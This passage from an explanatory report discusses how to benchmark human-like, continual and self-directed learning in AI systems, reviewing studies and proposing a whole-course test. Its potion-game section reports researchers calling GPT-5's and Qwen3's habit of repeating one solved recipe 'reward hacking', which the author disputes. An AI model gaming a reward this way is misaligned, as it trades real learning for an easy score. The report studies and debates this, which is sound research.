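| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that full context outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. That holds for ACE and for the notepads in the table, but Mem0 and full context performed almost equally when both used GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad did better than full context, with a gain of 9.4% against 6.2%. The sequences contain only tens of problems, so a model can keep most or all of the record in context. It could not do that over a thirty-year education, and the advantage of keeping everything would disappear.

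The best gain was 25.4%, but even a perfect learner might not have gained four times as much. In the radio sequence, the agent has to report which parts of a frequency band are in use, and the scoring counts every channel from the start. Some channels are almost silent for the first 30 or even 60 of the 90 scans, so even an ideal learner would miss them for a while. There is also no human result for comparison.

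The researchers split the gain into stability and plasticity. They measured stability on the first problem after each change in the environment, when the system could rely only on earlier knowledge, and plasticity on the problems that followed, when it could adapt. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with full context, showed almost no stability, so their gains came mostly from repeated exposure to the same conditions and largely vanished when the conditions changed. A professor needs both abilities, and two systems with the same overall gain can differ greatly in how much of it comes from each.

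The systems often kept an early mistaken belief despite feedback that their answers were wrong, or relied too heavily on the latest problems. In the disease-forecasting sequence, the best system learned almost nothing. The studies it worked from contained confounding variables, which affect both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, and the resulting correlations apparently misled it. Experience helped much more in sales forecasting, where Claude Code reached a gain of 65.1%.

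A gain over a whole sequence of tasks doesn't show what the system reused. *AgentCL*, a 2026 framework by Shu and colleagues, isolates reuse by comparing two kinds of task stream. "Compositional" streams are designed so that a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier task will be useful again, while "naive" streams have no such guarantee. If an agent improves equally in both, it may only have become used to the format. A larger improvement in the compositional streams would indicate that it had built on earlier work, as a student uses algebra to learn calculus. The framework also includes MemProbe, a method that stores past interactions and insights so that researchers can study how memory design affects learning.

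Other benchmarks make tasks depend on each other in different ways. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes one, SkillFlow, in which agents begin with no stored skills and build them over families of tasks that share a workflow. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses a sequence of small machine-learning research projects. In each, the agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and chooses a final solution within a fixed budget. The researchers measure how earlier projects change the agent's starting point, exploration and result. This design is the closest of these to a professor's work, because experience can improve the agent's choice of what to try as well as its answer.

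### Memory as a tenth of intelligence

In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI systems on ten abilities, including long-term memory, using a method modelled on human intelligence testing. They took the abilities from a well-established theory of human cognition, weighted each at 10%, and set 100% at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both scored near zero on storing new information over the long term.

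With these weights, a system could score 90% without being able to store anything. That may be reasonable for a profile of present abilities, but a whole-course test couldn't give storage only a tenth of the weight, because a learner that kept nothing would never get beyond the first lesson. The scores are also for models from 2023 and 2025, and shouldn't be applied to systems such as Astra or Opus 5.5. Anyone rescoring those would first have to decide whether notes count as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts as a way of working around missing storage, but someone who counted notes would have to give Opus 5.5 some credit for its gains in EBR-bench.

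### Whether notes are enough

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field now largely treats continual learning as managing context. There are good reasons for this. Notes have improved results in EBR-bench and in the chess experiment of Singh and colleagues, where Claude Fable 5 nearly doubled its score with frozen weights. Adding a note doesn't erase an old one, and people can read and correct notes but not weights. Professors also look things up and keep records.

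Professors do most of their thinking without looking anything up. A professor notices a mistake in a student's argument at once, but an agent that relies on notes has to suspect a mistake before it searches for the relevant note. Thirty years of words would fill a million-token context window at least 350 times, so the agent could see only a small fraction of them at any moment.

A larger context window evidently helps some models but not others. In one of Epoch's comparisons, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher on EBR-bench when the software compacted its context into a summary at 250,000 tokens than when it waited until the window was nearly full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier compaction.

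It is also hard to turn written advice into skill. When Epoch launched EBR-bench, it gave the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives and remained far below the expert. This suggests that better notes would not have been enough for those models, because they couldn't fully use good advice. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, but a learner that needs every step spelled out has not acquired much skill, and the guide's writer had already done the learning for it.

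None of this shows that continued training would do better. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Epoch tested a method that changes a model's weights, so their results only compare ways of using frozen models. Training a model on each day's experience might turn advice into skill, or it might make the model forget the subjects it learned the year before.

A learner with a near-blank start cannot read, so it can't use notes, and the BabyLM models did not develop robust in-context learning from a child-sized amount of text. In its first years, such a learner has to learn by changing its weights, or whatever it has in their place. The claim that notes and long context are enough can only apply to a learner that is already educated, as every model in these benchmarks was.

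It remains an open question whether learning after school has to change the weights, and a tester could investigate it directly. Two copies of the same learner, at about the level of a school leaver, would take the same university courses. Both would have unlimited notes, but one would have frozen weights while the other continued training. Both would sit unannounced examinations in old subjects, with and without their notes. If the copy with frozen weights kept up in new courses as well as old ones, learning after school would not have to change the weights.

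## Choosing what to learn and learning from teachers

Both copies in that experiment would take courses somebody else had picked. People start choosing some of what they learn as infants. A toddler with a new toy may bang it to see what happens, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or imagine what else the toy could do. Dupoux and colleagues use this example because the child switches between these ways of learning without being told to. If she becomes a professor, she will also have to decide which questions deserve years of work.

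In most AI training, engineers choose the data, the goals and the order. In schools, teachers also choose the material and its order, but a pupil still has to notice what she hasn't understood, decide when to ask and find something to do when the lesson is over. A test of human-like learning can therefore include a syllabus, as long as the learner does these things itself.

### Watching, acting and switching

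Dupoux and colleagues divide the work of learning among three systems, which their two-loop scheme sets up at birth. System A learns by observing. For example, newborns can distinguish speech sounds from many languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get better at the sounds of their own language and worse at others, just from listening. Observation alone doesn't determine what the learner should look at next, and it is a poor way to learn about causes. A child who only watched would see umbrellas and rain together but couldn't test whether umbrellas cause rain.

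System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to walk. Infants start by rolling, crawling and wobbling, and keep what works, rather than copying how adults move. Acting can reveal causes, but it usually takes many attempts and needs a clear measure of success. It is especially slow for a body with many joints, because there are so many possible movements.

Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A's predictions let B plan instead of trying everything, and B's actions give A more informative observations. Imitation needs both, because a child sees an adult's hand from the outside but has to work out which commands to send to her own, smaller hand. Robot developers often avoid this problem by having a person operate the robot directly, which records the right commands but limits how many skills they can add.

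System M selects which system learns, and from what, by monitoring signals such as prediction error and uncertainty. Infants, for example, attend most to sequences of intermediate complexity, and older children may explore or ask for help when they realize they don't know enough.

The choice of signal matters. If M always sent the learner to whatever A predicted worst, the learner might watch television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. One of the alternatives that Dupoux and colleagues mention is learning progress, or how much the error falls with practice:

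$$\text{progress} = \text{error before} - \text{error after}$$

Suppose the error stays at 0.9 during an hour of static and at 0.05 during an hour with a familiar picture book, but falls from 0.6 to 0.4 during an hour with a new puzzle. Only the puzzle produces progress, so M would choose it.

Researchers have built parts of such a controller, including curiosity rewards that help programs explore video games. In the full design, M never changes during life, although Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that people learn new ways of learning at school. They argue that a fixed controller could still support learning from instruction, but no one has tested this.

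### Six potions and a surprise test

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines what language models do when they can choose their own goals. In the study's game, a player picks one of six potions and tries to brew it by selecting two or four ingredients in the right order. The game then shows whether the recipe worked. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible sequences, and a four-ingredient one has 24.

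After a short practice with assigned potions, players had 144 turns to brew whatever they liked. A surprise test then covered all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes players could work out from the others. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. The models played in text and could see the full record of their earlier turns. People received no extra reward for learning the recipes.

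To measure how widely players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of turns spent on potion *i*, the entropy *H* and the corresponding effective number of potions *n* are:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i \qquad n = e^{H}$$

A player who brews all six potions equally often has an *n* of 6, and one who always brews the same potion has an *n* of 1. The last column gives the *n* that corresponds to each group's average entropy.

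| Player | Correct in free play | Correct in surprise test | Effective number of potions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 1.1 |

In the median run, GPT-5 succeeded on every turn of free play but then got only one-sixth of the test right. It had evidently found one recipe and brewed it repeatedly. People failed more often in free play because they kept returning to potions they hadn't solved, but they knew more at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually stuck with the first potion on the list, even though its attempts kept failing. Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour, tried many potions but learned few recipes.

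Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as "reward hacking". That seems harsh, because the models' instructions described a game about making potions, with no requirement to learn every recipe. The result is still relevant to self-direction, meaning what a learner does when nobody has given it a goal.

GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, its test score rose from 22% to 32%, and Qwen3's rose from 19% to 38%. Replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words made little difference to either model. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the version people played through a web browser, with more reasoning, and scored only 18% on the test. Newer models may behave differently, and Gemini's 99% shows that not all language models get stuck on one goal.

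A self-directed learner must also know when to give up on a goal. In a second game, players chose a type of sea animal to collect and could switch when another became more plentiful, but they lost their progress if they did. People tend to stay with a goal for too long in this game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far less willing to switch than people were, doing so once in 10 of its 40 runs and never in the other 30. A benchmark should measure how well the learner's choices work, because rewarding resemblance to people would also reward their mistakes.

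### Learning from tutorial videos

Once a learner has chosen a subject, a good teacher can save it much of the trial and error. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, using about 15 hours of YouTube lessons on chess openings (48 videos). Their system first writes questions about each video and keeps those that the model can't answer without help. It then writes a kind of textbook from the videos, tests the model on the questions again and rewrites the chapters that led to wrong answers. It keeps a new version only if the score improves. The model's weights never change. To answer a new question, it reads the textbook's table of contents and opens up to three chapters.

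The final test had 110 multiple-choice questions from 24 other videos, each with a single frame from the video.

| Model | No videos | 12 videos | 24 videos | 36 videos | 48 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.3% | 48.2% | 57.3% | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.8% | 46.4% | 52.7% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 54.5% | 57.3% | 69.1% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.3% | 39.1% | 42.7% | 49.1% | 54.5% |

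GPT-5.2 scored 37.3% when it could only search the subtitles of all 48 videos, the same as with no videos. Organizing the lessons and checking what was still missing therefore mattered more than access to the words. Using the video frames also helped, as Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 62.1% with a textbook based on subtitles alone and 71.8% with one based on both subtitles and frames.

However, GPT-5.2 wrote the textbook that all four models used, so the other three were reading another model's notes rather than learning from the videos. Progress was also less steady in a second subject, the image-editing program Photoshop, where the score rose from 21.2% with no videos to 40.0% with eight, fell to 35.8% with twelve and reached 49.7% with sixteen.

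In chess games between two copies of GPT-5.2, the copy with the textbook had the better position in 51% of games after two moves, 69% after three and 62.5% after five. Zhao and colleagues highlight the 69% figure.

To compare the system with humans, the researchers watched the videos and answered the questions themselves. They scored higher than the system at every stage and often needed only one good lesson on an opening. They call this comparison a small-scale reference that doesn't represent people in general. They had built the test and may have already known some of the questions, so their scores could be too high.

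A video can't answer questions or notice that a pupil is lost, so this experiment is closer to a recorded lecture than to tutoring. But the system did choose some of its lessons. The researchers chose the subject and gave the system only the names of twelve openings. It then checked which were missing from its table of contents and searched YouTube for lessons.

### Gopnik's argument about children

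Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that children explore in a way that language models do not. At a 2026 event in Los Angeles, reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she distinguished imitation (learning what other people already know) from innovation (discovering something new about the world). Children are good at both. She says that when a situation calls for a new idea, four-year-olds are "incredibly good", adults are less so, and large models are "terrible".

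Gopnik compares language models to the folktale of stone soup, in which travellers claim to make soup from stones while the villagers contribute the vegetables and chicken. The models similarly owe much of their ability to the millions of people who wrote their training text, and to others who labelled data and rated answers. She therefore considers them a cultural technology, like printing or libraries, for passing on knowledge rather than discovering it.

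Gopnik and her colleagues tested this in an earlier paper, *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, which compared how well models and children discover new tools and new causal structures. The paper predates the current models, so it is weak evidence about what they can do. Gopnik says she would change her mind if a system explored the external world by itself and revised its views based on what it found. She says that would be more like the intelligence of a two-year-old.

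The best reply is that some systems already do part of this. Nobody had published the rules of the private ARC-AGI-3 games, so GPT-6 Astra had to find them by playing. The research agents in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* can get a result that no person has written down. Reinforcement learning also trains models on their own attempts, so even their training isn't purely imitation.

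These examples make "terrible" hard to defend as a general verdict, but they don't fully meet Gopnik's condition. People built the games and research tasks and decided what counted as success, whereas a two-year-old explores a physical world and finds things to do in it. The potion game suggests that this difference matters, because a model may explore well when told to win but stop after one success when it has to choose its own goal.

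Molinaro and colleagues point out that some automated research systems already use language models to judge which problems are interesting. Developers assume that the models have learned this judgement from human writing, but the potion results are a reason to test that assumption before relying on it.

### Scoring choices rather than activity

A benchmark of self-directed learning should test what the learner knows afterwards, including things it never chose to practise. The amount of exploration is a poor measure, because a player who chose potions and ingredients at random would have an effective number of potions close to six, higher than people's 5.3, but would get only about 7% of the surprise test right. Success in free play is also a poor measure, because it would rank GPT-5 first.

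Even that score mixes good choices with fast learning. To separate them, a tester could give three copies of the same learner equal amounts of practice. One would choose its own tasks, one would get random tasks, and one would follow an expert's plan. All three would then take the same unannounced test, and the value of the learner's choices would be:

$$\text{value of choosing} = \frac{T_{\text{self}} - T_{\text{random}}}{T_{\text{expert}} - T_{\text{random}}}$$

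Each *T* is a test score. If random practice leads to 40 marks, the expert's plan to 80 and the learner's own choices to 70, the value is 30/40, or 75%. A learner that kept choosing the same task and scored 20 would get −50%. A learner could also beat the expert's plan by knowing its own weaknesses better than the expert does. People can't be copied, so the tester would randomly assign volunteers to the three groups.

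The test world would need to contain far more than anyone could learn in the time allowed. With only six potions, a developer could train a model to practise each in turn, and it would do well without any judgement. A larger world could include some recipes that are useful in many others, some that are useful in none, and a few that change every time and so can't be learned. The final test would ask the learner to make new things from the useful recipes. To do well, a learner would have to notice which recipes were worth practising and leave the unlearnable ones alone.

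The same test could include a teacher who answers a limited number of questions. A learner that asked about everything would run out of questions before it reached the hard recipes, while one that never asked would waste turns on problems a single answer could have solved.

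## A test of the whole course

Each test described so far covers one part of an education, such as learning first words, an unfamiliar game or a series of related courses. A test of the whole course has to follow one learner through all the parts, so the tester must first decide where the course ends.

### What "professor level" means

A professor can do at least four things: pass expert examinations in her subject, produce original work that other specialists accept, teach people who don't know the subject, and learn a new field when her research requires it. Professor level here means doing all four in at least one subject, about as well as an ordinary member of a university department. It doesn't require a discovery as important as relativity, which almost no professor makes.

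People usually acquire these abilities together, because the same years of study produce them all. AI systems have acquired the first ability and part of the second in a different way.

The best models now pass expert examinations with little difficulty. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), physicists wrote 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each take a world-class expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of less than $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. In mathematics, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated in September,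 meaning it can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another.

Switching off internet access hardly changed the models' accuracy on the physics problems. The physicists suggest that the models had absorbed much of the scientific literature in training and could reproduce the necessary formulas from memory. If so, the scores reflect an enormous amount of reading, and we can't infer from them how well a model would have done after reading only as much as a physicist has.

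Original work looks like a harder test of learning, because nobody can memorize a result that doesn't exist yet. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and an independent advisory group it consulted has not endorsed the findings. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

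Nobody has independently verified the manuscripts as a whole. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Specialists may not accept even a correct proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found the paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

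A more certain result followed in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond what he knew of some of the mathematics.

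The Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the proof. In *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Brian Conrad criticizes Alpöge for releasing something he didn't fully understand. A professor is expected to explain her proof to colleagues and students, which is one reason to make teaching a separate part of the end point.

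Models have done less well when the question is open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. This is limited evidence, since there were only two cases and the developer has since replaced the model. Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense, because a researcher with an open question has to decide what would count as an answer, whereas a conjecture states this exactly.

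The models in all these cases had read far more than any person could, so even the Riemann proof is no evidence of what a learner could achieve with a human amount of experience.

A tester could measure teaching ability by randomly assigning pupils to the system or to human teachers and comparing how much each group learned. But a system could teach well by drawing on the same enormous amount of reading. Of the four abilities, only learning a new field tests learning directly, because the tester can record what the system knew beforehand and count what it needed to learn the field.

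### Jobs, degrees and driving lessons

Earlier proposals choose different end points. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. He hoped developers would build general systems that could be taught any job, but specialized machines, one for each job, would score just as well. In Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, a machine must enrol at a university, take the same classes as everyone else and earn a degree. It would attend lectures and study continuously alongside classmates for several years, but it could arrive with any amount of knowledge.

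In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) suggests a test that works like a short period of employment. A judge designs several days of work for a candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and ordinary software. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

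The judge doesn't reveal the job beforehand, so developers can't tune a system to a published set of questions. Ng sees this as the main advantage over fixed benchmarks. But passing depends only on the final performance, so a model that had already read thousands of call-centre manuals could pass without learning anything from the training. To measure learning, the judge would also have to test the model before the training.

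Byrnes's driving example, with 18 years of varied experience followed by 30 hours of practice, is closer to a whole course. It specifies both the long preparation and the short final lesson, and requires the same learning method throughout. Byrnes doesn't offer it as a benchmark, so he doesn't specify the starting state or the checks along the way. Driving is also a much less advanced end point than a professorship.

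Dupoux and colleagues propose two levels of testing. "Unit tests" would examine each part of their design separately. The observing part would have to recognize new things from little data, the acting part adapt to a new task from a few attempts with rare rewards, and the controller switch sensibly between ways of learning as its surroundings changed. "Integration tests" would examine the whole learner, for instance by counting how many tries it needs to learn a new video game, or how many hours of speech it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

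Both levels of testing are useful. If a learner takes ten times as long as a child to learn a language, the integration test reveals the delay, and the unit tests could show whether the learner failed to distinguish the sounds or kept listening to things it had already learned. However, the published examples stop well before university.

### Rediscovering old science

To test a system at the end of the course, Demis Hassabis proposes training it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggests using a recent discovery that a model shouldn't know about yet to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He thinks science depends more on a pupil who doubts what everyone else accepts than on one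 who gets every answer right.

Researchers have begun to build models that could take such a test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. When the researchers gave models of this kind a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, the models sometimes wrote a correct new one. Each correct program was either one simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it.

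Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. Old books contain modern introductions, and some modern documents carry the wrong date. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts, while older software makes so many mistakes that a model learns only 30% as efficiently from its output as from a human transcription. Levine and colleagues also introduced some modern influence by using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers in later training.

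An outsider can't easily confirm that the cut-off has worked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test that uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to find the point at which descriptions of events become harder for a model to predict. In models trained on historical text, the difficulty does rise around the cut-off. But *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, found a gradual rise that began before the model's official cut-off of 1840, partly because many of the court chronicles in its training text end in 1820. Some models without that cut-off showed a similar rise. The test measures how well the training text covers each year, so it can miss a few leaked pages, which could be enough to reveal a theory.

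Michael Hla has tried this experiment with Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights trained on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Berecki reports in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina* that the model failed to find relativity or quantum physics. Its failure is weak evidence of what a larger model might do, because it is tiny by current standards and nearly every physicist alive in 1900 also missed both.

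Another approach is to let a model read everything and then disguise the problem. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's own terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much the terms can matter. The researchers showed a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model pairs of rival scientific explanations and asked which one was a reinterpretation. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, but in only 48% when the researchers renamed everything, which is no better than guessing.

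Relativity was the exception, and the model identified it every time because its algebra contains an expression that is recognizable whatever the symbols are called. Renaming also seems to have removed clues that a good reasoner could fairly use, as well as hiding familiar history. Accuracy fell from 83% to 25% on two constructed examples, which presumably had no history for the model to remember.

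*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) avoids both problems by testing models on the physics of invented worlds. It divides discovery into finding a regularity in observations, stating it so that someone else can apply it, predicting from it, and reviewing it. Scoring each step separately shows where a model fails, which a single verdict on general relativity could not.

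Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects language models to fail at a step before any of these. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that they can find patterns and are rapidly mastering formal proof but can't invent a new kind of explanation. Training works by reducing errors, and Newton's physics produced hardly any. His example, described in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, is a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers explained it by proposing an undiscovered planet, and Zahavy thinks an error-reducing machine would have done the same. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions.

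The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because people had already stated the conjecture and Zahavy counts proof among the things machines can do. The proof may still contain the kind of invention he means. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes an earlier interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof is so long that mathematicians can't yet say whether it contains either.

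Even a perfect result on the 1911 test would not show human-like learning, because the test restricts when the training text was written but not how much of it there is. Talkie was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 700 times the number of words a person meets in thirty years. For Machina Mirabilis, the multiple was about 60. The test also demands far more than an ordinary professor could achieve, and it tells the system which problem to work on, whereas Einstein had to recognize for himself that there was a problem.

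### Rules for a full test

None of these proposals specifies the whole course. The rules below are this report's own, drawn from the proposals and results discussed so far, and nobody has run a test that follows them.

| Rule | Shortcut it blocks |
|---|---|
| Developers declare everything the learner starts with, in at most 0.75 GB, and use no text or school material to make it | Hiding an education in the starting weights |
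| The learner gets a human amount of experience: about 175,000 waking hours, including some 350 million words | Reading the whole web |
| Developers don't change the learner or select its lessons once it has started | Having engineers do part of the learning |
| One learner lives one life, without sharing experience between copies | Splitting an education among thousands of copies |
| The learner takes tests at set stages from infancy to research | Preparing only for the final examination |
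| The later tests include fields that nobody has published | Recalling answers or practising on similar questions |
| People take the same tests under the same conditions | Choosing tasks or pass marks that suit a machine |
| The score is the experience needed to reach each set level, or "samples to criterion" | Making up for slow learning with extra practice |

Human pupils have teachers, so the learner should have them too. The tester would hire the teachers, who would see the learner's work but not its weights or the coming tests. They could explain a lesson again if the learner was confused, but they couldn't adjust its learning rate, because no school can do that for a child. Everything the teachers wrote or said to the learner would count towards its 350 million words, as would anything it looked up in a library.

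The rule about copies must also forbid rewinding, because reinforcement learning often has a model attempt one problem hundreds of times from the same state. A student can retry a problem, but she remembers the first attempt and has already spent time on it. A learner could replay its own memories without breaking the rule, provided that the tester recorded the amount of replay separately.

Developers could get around all of this by starting many runs and publishing only the best. If each run had a 1% chance of passing, a hundred runs would produce at least one pass about 63% of the time. Developers should register every run before it begins and report the ones that fail.

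The stages could follow a human education. At the infant level, the learner would show that it expects hidden objects to keep existing and can tell speech sounds apart. At about three it would use words for things it had seen, and at ten it would read, do arithmetic and learn an unfamiliar game. On leaving school, it would take new courses and later sit unannounced exams in old ones. In the last years, it would choose a research question, produce work that specialists accept without knowing who wrote it, teach beginners, and learn a field outside its own.

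A machine may develop in a different order from a human, so the tester shouldn't fail a learner that reads before it can catch a ball. The stages mainly prevent a developer from spending the whole budget on one narrow subject. They also show where a failed run went wrong, which a single examination after thirty years would not.

At each stage *k*, the tester would divide the experience *E* that the learner needed by the median among people who reached the same level:

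$$r_k = \frac{E_k^{\text{learner}}}{E_k^{\text{people}}}$$

If people typically reach a certain level in algebra after 400 hours of lessons and practice, and the learner needs 600, the ratio is 1.5. If the learner could not reach a stage with any amount of the permitted experience, that stage would count as a failure and have no ratio. The tester would report the ratios separately, as with computation and energy, instead of merging them into one score.

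In the early stages, the tester could compare the machine with ordinary children. Most people never become professors, so comparing the machine with professors in the last stage means comparing it with people selected for having succeeded. The fair question at that stage is whether the machine needed more experience than they did to reach that level.

### Time, surroundings and upbringing

A full run in the ordinary world would take about thirty years, and its design would be out of date long before the end. A single run would also yield very little information. If a type of learner had a 20% chance of reaching professor level, five runs would all fail about a third of the time, so even five failures would be weak evidence against that type.

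A simulated world could shorten the wait. At 1,000 times normal speed, thirty years would pass in eleven days. That is fast enough to test a few finished learners but perhaps not to create one, because Dupoux and colleagues expect the search for a good starting state to need millions of lives. At eleven days each, a million lives would take about 30,000 years if run one after another, or three years if run 10,000 at a time.

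No suitable simulated world exists yet. It would need realistic sights and sounds, objects that respond to handling, and conditions that change over the years. Dupoux and colleagues consider other people, including teachers, especially hard to simulate at scale. Human teachers can't work at 1,000 times their normal speed. A language model could replace them, but it would have been trained on trillions of tokens, and it might pass some of its knowledge to the learner in a more convenient form than any human teacher could.

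The research stage is also difficult because a simulated chemistry laboratory contains only the chemistry its programmers put there. A learner could rediscover their rules but couldn't find out anything new about matter. It would have to move to a real laboratory or choose a subject such as mathematics, where a proof is just as valid inside a computer. Automated equipment might help it work in a real laboratory. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that Claude already controls laser pulses in an experiment on a rubidium atom at Yale, and that the experiment can produce in one night what would take a person a week.

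A human upbringing also includes a body, a family, friends and years of being looked after. No tester could reproduce all of that, and it might be wrong to try. Dupoux and colleagues point out that such learners may depend on signals that work like pain or fear, which raises the unresolved question of whether they would have moral status. That question would apply to every learner in a search that ran through millions of lives.

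The mismatch between an AI's upbringing and a child's is a limited objection, because people become professors after very different childhoods. Helen Keller, for example, earned a degree without sight or hearing. Current models also learn from at least 20,000 times as many words as a person does. Matching a child's experience only to within a factor of ten would still leave a gap of at least 2,000-fold, so an approximate match could be enough to distinguish a human-like learner from a current model.

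### A new field from one book

A tester without time to simulate a childhood could start with the last part of the course and measure how efficiently an educated learner picks up a field that didn't exist before. The design below is also this report's own proposal, except for the undisclosed task, which comes from Ng.

A small team of specialists would invent a field in secret, such as the chemistry of a world with different elements or a branch of mathematics with unfamiliar basic objects. They would write one textbook of about 100,000 words, with exercises, and train one teacher. AI systems and a group of recent graduates would each get the book, four weeks and up to 200 questions for the teacher. The tester would record how many pages, exercises and questions each learner needed to reach a set mark.

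Every candidate would take the exam once before opening the book. If a system already did well, it would have recognized the field from something it had already learned, as the OpenAI model recognized relativity from its algebra, and the team would have to start again. Each field could be used for only one round, because developers would soon train models on it and on thousands of imitations.

The examination would test the four abilities of a professor. Candidates would solve set problems, then work on a few questions that the field's inventors hadn't answered. They would teach the field to a newcomer, whose marks would count toward their own. Finally, they would get a short introduction to a second, related invented field, to see whether the first had made it easier to learn.

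A book of this length fits easily into the context window of a leading model, so a model could answer by rereading the relevant page. That is a legitimate way to work, but it doesn't show that the model has retained anything. The candidates would therefore take another examination after a month of other tasks, half of it with the book and their notes and half without.

If a model needed no more pages and questions than the graduates, it would have learned the field as efficiently as an educated adult. That would disprove the claim that models always need hundreds of experts to acquire a new skill. But the model would have processed trillions of tokens before it saw the first page, compared with a graduate's few hundred million, so the result would not show how it might have learned to read. A four-week test could not show whether the model could keep learning for decades. The inventors would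 also have chosen the field and made sure that it was consistent and worth studying, whereas researchers have to choose a field without that assurance.

### Why human-like learning may not matter

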